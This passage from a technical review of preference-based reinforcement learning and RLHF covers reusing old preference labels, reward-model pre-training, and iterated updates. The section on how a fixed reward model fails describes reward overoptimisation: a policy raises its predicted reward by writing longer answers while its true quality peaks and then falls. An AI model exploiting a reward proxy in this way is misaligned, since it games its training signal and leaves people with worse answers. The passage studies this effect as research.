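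Two of those baselines help explain the result. PEARL matches old and new clips directly by their states and actions, and its labels were less accurate, especially across robots. The few-shot method of Hejna and Sadigh did poorly even though it received 100 human labels on the new task. It had only 100 labels on each old task, compared with 150,000 in its original experiments, so it evidently needs many more labels from old tasks.

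The ablations separate the effect of the starting point from that of the transferred labels. With a randomly initialised reward model, the agent learned more slowly at first, but on several tasks it caught up once enough transferred labels had accumulated. The confidence weights made little difference on Drawer Close and more on Walker Walk and Stack, where the arm has to place one cube on another. On both of those tasks, the old labels lack something decisive, such as a gait between standing and running, so weighting seems to help most when some matches are poor.

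On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts across two tasks with PrefO2O and in 3 of 20 with PEARL. PrefO2O still depends on old tasks that reward similar things. If the new task needs a kind of behaviour that no old comparison covers, no choice of weights will supply it, and in this setting nobody corrects the labels later.

That leaves the original question largely untested. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had no fresh human labels to weigh against the old ones, while Hejna and Sadigh removed the old ones from the loss. A more direct experiment would give an agent both old and fresh human labels, vary $w$ from 0 to 1, and repeat this with old labels from closer and more distant tasks. Christiano and colleagues keep only the latest 3,000 labels, which amounts to giving those labels a weight of 1 and older ones a weight of 0.

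### A rater's competence as part of the model

*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives a more principled, theoretical answer, but for a much simpler setting. It studies a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and immediately receives a reward. There are no states, and a choice doesn't change the rewards available later. Each option is a vector $a$, and its expected reward is $\langle a,\theta\rangle$, the inner product with an unknown vector $\theta$. The agent starts with stored comparisons, but its online feedback is a noisy numerical reward, so the method doesn't address fresh comparisons.

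The model of the rater has two parameters. The rater holds an opinion $\vartheta$ about the true reward vector and answers according to

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\langle a-b,\,\vartheta\rangle}},\qquad \vartheta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\theta,\tfrac{1}{\lambda^2}I\right)$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how carefully the rater answers. At $\beta=0$ the answers are random, and at very large $\beta$ they follow the rater's opinion exactly. $\lambda$ measures how well the rater knows the true reward. A rater with a small $\lambda$ can answer consistently but wants something different from what the true reward favors.

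The algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses Bayes' rule to turn the stored labels into a probability distribution over $\theta$. Before each choice it draws one $\theta$ from this distribution, picks the option that would be best if that draw were true, and updates the distribution with the reward. The agent therefore concentrates on fewer options as it becomes more certain about $\theta$. $\beta$ and $\lambda$ determine how much the stored labels narrow the distribution, so nobody has to set a weight for those labels by hand.

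### A two-option example

The same reasoning works when the fresh feedback is also a comparison. Say one of two options, A or B, is better by a known amount, and the agent doesn't know which. If $\beta$ times that amount is 1, a knowledgeable rater picks the better option 73% of the time. Starting from even odds, the log-odds that A is better are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A better})}{P(\text{B better})}=w\,(n_A-n_B)+(m_A-m_B)$$

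where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count old labels for each option, $m_A$ and $m_B$ count fresh ones, and $w$ is the weight of an old label. The agent is 95% sure of A once the log-odds reach 2.94, which takes a net lead of three fresh labels if it ignores the old ones.

A is better than B, and there are ten old labels. Seven of them might favour A if the rater was reliable, or B if the rater wanted something else. The table gives the average number of fresh labels the agent needs from a knowledgeable rater before it is 95% sure that A is better.

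| Old labels | Ignored ($w=0$) | Half weight ($w=0.5$) | Full weight ($w=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 favour A | 6.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 favour B | 6.5 | 10.8 | 15.1 |

When stored labels are fully trusted, good ones remove the need for all 6.5 fresh labels, while bad ones increase the number needed by 8.6. Giving stored labels half weight keeps two thirds of the saving when they are good and halves the increase when they are bad.

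In preference-based reinforcement learning the delay could be much longer, because the agent produces the clips that the teacher compares. After seven old labels for B and three for A, all counted at full weight, the agent gives A a probability of 1.8%. If it picks the behaviour in each clip with these probabilities, only about one pair in 28 contains both options. The other pairs provide no information about which option is better.

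More labels from the same mistaken rater don't help either. If the two options have independent rewards, A is truly better by 1 and $\lambda=1$, there is a 24% probability that the rater's opinion puts B ahead of A. Asking that rater a thousand times reveals the opinion more precisely but doesn't correct it. A training loss that treats those thousand labels as independent will be far too confident, so the weight of an archive should depend on its size, how many people contributed to it and how well they knew the task.

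### What the guarantees cover

Agnihotri and colleagues ask how many stored labels are enough to identify the best option. For two options and a perfectly knowledgeable rater, their condition for an error probability of at most $\epsilon$ is

$$N>\frac{\ln\big[(1/\epsilon-1)(1/p_0-1)\big]}{\beta\Delta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior probability that the better option is better, and $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. With even prior odds, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\beta\Delta=1$, the formula gives 2.94, which rounds up to three labels. Three labels are enough if they all agree. But a rater with $\beta\Delta=1$ is right 73% of the time, and a majority of three such answers is right only 82% of the time. It takes eleven answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time, so the condition seems too optimistic for noisy raters.

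The number of labels needed grows quickly with the number of options, because every important pair has to appear in the data. For ten equally common options with even prior odds, an error probability of 10% and a smallest difference of $\beta\Delta=1$, the general condition requires about 7,800 labels. Both conditions assume that $\lambda$ is infinite, so they don't cover a rater who is consistent but mistaken.

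The other guarantee concerns regret, the total reward that the agent loses over $T$ choices by not always picking the best option. If the stored labels narrow the options down to a set $\mathcal U$ that contains the best one with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, an earlier bound that Agnihotri and colleagues build on limits the expected regret to

$$\sqrt{T\,\mathbb E|\mathcal U|\,\ln\mathbb E|\mathcal U|+\epsilon\ln(K/\epsilon)}\;+\;C\,T\epsilon$$

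where $C$ is the range of expected rewards. Take 100 options, 1,000 choices and $C=1$. Without any narrowing, the bound is 679. If the old labels narrow the set to ten options and are almost certainly right ($\epsilon=0.01$), it falls to 162. If they exclude the best option half the time, the last term alone is 500 and keeps growing with every choice. Misplaced trust therefore hurts more the longer the agent relies on it. Agnihotri and colleagues extend this to a bound that depends on the size of the stored dataset and on both $\beta$ and $\lambda$.

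In experiments, an approximate version of warmPref-PS that also works with infinitely many options reportedly performs substantially better than the baselines, including DPO and IPO, which fit a policy directly to stored preferences. The advantage matters most when the best policy is far from the one that produced the stored data. This supports collecting fresh feedback, but warmPref-PS receives numerical rewards online and the purely offline methods don't, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well it weighs the old labels.

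Two more recent methods are closer to robot training. PSPL (AISTATS 2026) uses comparisons of whole trajectories both offline and online, and BRIDGE (ICLR 2026) starts from demonstrations and refines the policy with preferences.

### Where theory and practice part

A fine-tuned reward network has no equivalent of the distribution over $\theta$. It stores one set of parameters and predicts a reward for every state without indicating how many labels support the prediction. An ensemble is a rough substitute, but networks that all first trained on the same old labels are likely to agree on whatever they learned from those labels, including the mistakes. Choosing queries by disagreement would then steer the teacher away from the comparisons that could correct the model.

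The bandit also makes extrapolation easy. One vector $\theta$ determines every reward, so labels on some options carry over correctly to others that share their features. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network, and on Pusher accurate labels of stored behaviour led to a policy much worse than random.

A bound on total regret also doesn't limit the transition gap. A total regret of 3,000 could mean losing 100 points in each of the first 30 episodes or 3 points in each of 1,000, and only the first is a serious drop at the switch. The bandit also has no critic, so a better reward estimate immediately improves its choices. Even with perfectly weighted labels, a robot's improvement is delayed while its critic adjusts to the new reward estimate.

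## Reward models for language models: pre-training and repeated updating

Chat models learn from comparisons much as simulated robots do, except that people compare two answers to a prompt and the policy is the language model itself. Many teams collect all the comparisons beforehand and never update the reward model, much as in the experiment where Christiano and colleagues gave their agents only early labels. Experiments on language models mostly show answers getting better at first and worse later, which is a slower failure than the drop one might expect when the policy starts following the reward model.

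### What differs from robots

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its output layer with a new one that produces a single number. Only the new layer starts from random parameters, so the network already represents a great deal about text before it is trained on comparisons. PEBBLE's reward model does not start from a pretrained network.

The policy is also already competent, usually because it has been trained on example answers. The first comparisons are therefore between sensible pieces of text, and no exploration phase is needed. But the policy also has more ability that further training could damage than a walker that has learned to move in varied ways but cannot yet walk.

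Most systems also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward becomes

$$R(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. At 5 nats, the policy typically gives its answers about 150 times the probability that the starting model gives them. At the beginning of training the two models are identical and the penalty is zero.

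Cheng and colleagues attribute the performance drop in robots to the critic, but some language-model training has no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, writes several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Raising every reward by 0.5 doesn't affect that comparison, whereas it would shift the estimates of a robot's critic by 50. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common algorithm, does train a critic, so it could still have some of the problem.

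### Pre-training on votes and edits

A reward model can also learn from existing preference data before it is trained on comparisons collected for its task. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call this preference model pre-training in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They trained language models on millions of pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, where votes or reverted edits indicate which text is better. They then fine-tuned the models on a much smaller set of comparisons for the target task.

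The saving in labels from pre-training was measured as higher accuracy for the same number of labels. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pre-training clearly helped models with more than about 1 billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less.

Pre-training worked better when it did not teach the model a full ranking. Askell and colleagues split each pair of texts into two tasks, matching the better text with a "good" tag and matching the worse text with a "bad" tag. This raised accuracy over training directly on the rankings by about 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on a forum's ranking has to unlearn it if the new task ranks texts differently. RIME's reward model may have the same problem after learning to rank states by novelty, while SDP's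 constant target gives the model no ranking to unlearn.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned on three sets of human or AI-assisted comparisons, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent, without and with pre-training.

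| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Deliberately flawed answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Votes by chatbot users | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

Pre-training generally helps most when there are the fewest labels. On 16 of the 18 accuracy tests, the pre-trained model with 7,000 pairs beat the model with 100,000 pairs and no pre-training. Without pre-training, the model with 7,000 pairs won on only five. This suggests that pre-training greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but the two sets also differ in quality, so measuring the reduction exactly would require varying the number of labels within a single set.

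More forum data did not improve performance on every kind of test. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on tests about matters of taste stopped improving early or got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with those of the people and AI models that labelled these tests.

Pre-training the reward model also improved the policy trained against it with GRPO. On in-house tests, the final score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 for code and from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing. These scores were measured after training, so they don't show how the policy behaved when it first began to follow the reward model.

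Votes are not essential. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, train a reward model to recognise whether two answers come from the same language model. Their method, POLAR, shows it an answer $A_1$ as a reference, another answer $A_2$ from the same model and an answer $B$ from a different one. The loss is

$$L=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\hat r(A_1,A_2)-\hat r(A_1,B)]}}$$

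People then rank three answers to each prompt. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. The loss has the same form in both stages.

Dou and colleagues tested reward models with and without pre-training by using them to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average score over 20 benchmarks was 56.5 before training. A 1.8-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 62.6 with pre-training and 59.5 without, and a 7-billion-parameter one raised it to 63.2 and 60.8. Part of POLAR's advantage over ordinary reward models comes from the reference answers, which the policy's trainers have to supply for every prompt. The versions with and without pre-training both used references, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect.

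The reward models without pre-training predicted preferences between fixed answers well but were worse for training a policy. Askell and colleagues had expected the two abilities to improve roughly together. Accuracy on a fixed test is evidently not enough, because the policy soon writes answers unlike those in the test.

### How a fixed reward model fails

Very early in the WorldPM training runs, the reward model chose correctly on 82% of pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy kept rising on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and stayed roughly the same on the others. A policy trained against the early model could increase its reward just by writing more. This resembles the walker example, where the early clips contain a lot of information about height and hardly any about speed.

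*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how such errors affect a policy. The experiment replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which supplied the labels and also the true score. A smaller reward model learned from the labels and then stayed fixed while the policy trained on it. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the predicted reward kept rising, but the true reward peaked and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curve for the true reward is

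$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta'\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on, among other things, the size of the reward model. The gain is largest at $\ln d=\alpha/\beta'-1$ and back to zero at $\ln d=\alpha/\beta'$. So if the true reward peaks at a divergence of 10 nats, the policy loses its whole gain only at about 74.

The curve rises from the start, which is evidence against a large initial drop. But it has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't describe the first few updates exactly, and a brief dip there could go unnoticed.

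Penalizing divergence increased the predicted reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true reward. The penalty can limit the damage by keeping the policy from moving too far, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

How far the policy can safely move depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$ nats:

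$$\Delta\le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p=0.01$, 100 comparisons allow a gain of at most $1.5s$, and a divergence beyond 1.1 nats can't raise this maximum. With 10,000 comparisons, 100 times as many, the maximum only slightly more than doubles, to $3.3s$, and a divergence beyond 5.3 nats can't raise it.

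The argument assumes that answers are independent draws, so a label gives no information about answers that were not compared. Real reward models generalise, so these numbers should not be read as practical limits. But the shape of the curve seems to hold in practice. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

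A competent policy can also lose one skill while gaining another. When Dou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B against an existing 20-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's score on general tasks rose from 15.6 to 26.5, but its coding score fell from 70.7 to 58.6, and its overall average hardly changed.

### Repeated rounds of comparisons

The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and train the reward model again. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced this as iterated online RLHF. A better policy produces more good answers, so the new labels help the reward model distinguish good answers from very good ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on a static dataset. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) published an open recipe for the same process. In practice,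 reward models seem to become outdated quickly, as *CharacterFlywheel* found.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to keep from one round of RLHF to the next. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of PPO. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons. The reward model started from the same language model in every round, so it couldn't carry over damage from its earlier training.

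Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or drawing a sample of constant size from all rounds, so full weight $w$ on old labels beat no weight. However, the pooled set was four times as large by the last round, and the sample did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. This suggests that the number of labels mattered more than the mixture. The gold model's preferences also stayed fixed, so the old labels never became outdated.

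The policy did best when it returned to its starting parameters in every round. Policies that carried on from the previous round could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average true score didn't exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the answers becoming less varied after so much training. Averaging the parameters of the old starting point and the trained policy gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

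The penalty in these experiments was very weak. With $\beta=0.0001$, a divergence of 200 nats lowers the reward by only 0.02, enough to shift a preference from 50% to 50.5%. Beyond roughly that divergence, the policy's true score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive after four rounds. A stronger penalty might have left the carried-over policies in better condition.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared update schedules on a 9-billion-parameter model with simulated human choices. Their periodic version pools all the labels and restarts both the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 comparisons, much like the best combination in the four-round experiment. Their online version keeps both networks and updates them after every 64 comparisons.

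Earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the signal that trains the policy. If the reward model gives an answer a probability $p$ of beating its rival, the signal is

$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. Without $\epsilon$, the signals are 0.1 and −0.1. With $\epsilon=0.02$, they are 0.12 and −0.08, so training raises the better answer's probability more strongly than it lowers the other's. This may help because lowering an answer's probability doesn't determine which other answers become more likely, and some could be worse.

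The full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. It also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses this estimate to choose which answers to compare, so fresh data alone may not explain the tenfold reduction. Still, carrying over the policy worked here, perhaps because the policy could change only a little between reward model updates.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) also collects comparisons from the changing policy but adds a safeguard against errors in the reward model. The comparisons define a set of plausible reward models, and training becomes a game in which the policy must do well under a reward model chosen from that set to oppose it. The method outperformed other preference-based methods on five benchmark datasets. Its theoretical guarantee limits only total regret, so performance could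 still drop briefly, as with warmPref-PS.

Other methods try to refresh the reward model without collecting new human comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights each old comparison by how likely the current policy is to write its two answers. If the policy has become three times as likely to write the first answer and half as likely to write the second, the pair counts 1.5 times. As with PrefO2O, weighting can't make up for missing comparisons. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's new answers, using the reward model's own scores. Like RIME's filter, this depends on the reward model already being roughly right.

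### A sudden drop or a slow decline

These studies report that performance declines as training continues, usually after an initial improvement, but none measures a drop at the moment when a policy switches to a new reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also reports that performance improves at first, then often begins to regress. The collapse of earlier online algorithms may have been more sudden, but it came after training had been under way for some time.

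Wolf and colleagues could easily have missed a short dip, because they tested their policies every 300 steps and averaged the scores by divergence, which can combine results from different points in training. Resetting the policy to its starting parameters also lowers its score at the start of a round if the previous round had improved it, but this drop isn't evidence about the new reward model.

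A direct test would work better with policies that continue from one round to the next. The experimenters would make three copies of a policy, then switch one to the new reward model, keep one on the old reward model and train one on the gold reward. They would score all three after every few updates and repeat the test with reward models fitted to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. If only the copy on the new reward model got worse straight away, that model would be the likely cause. If the copy on the gold reward did too, even a correct reward would not have prevented the drop.
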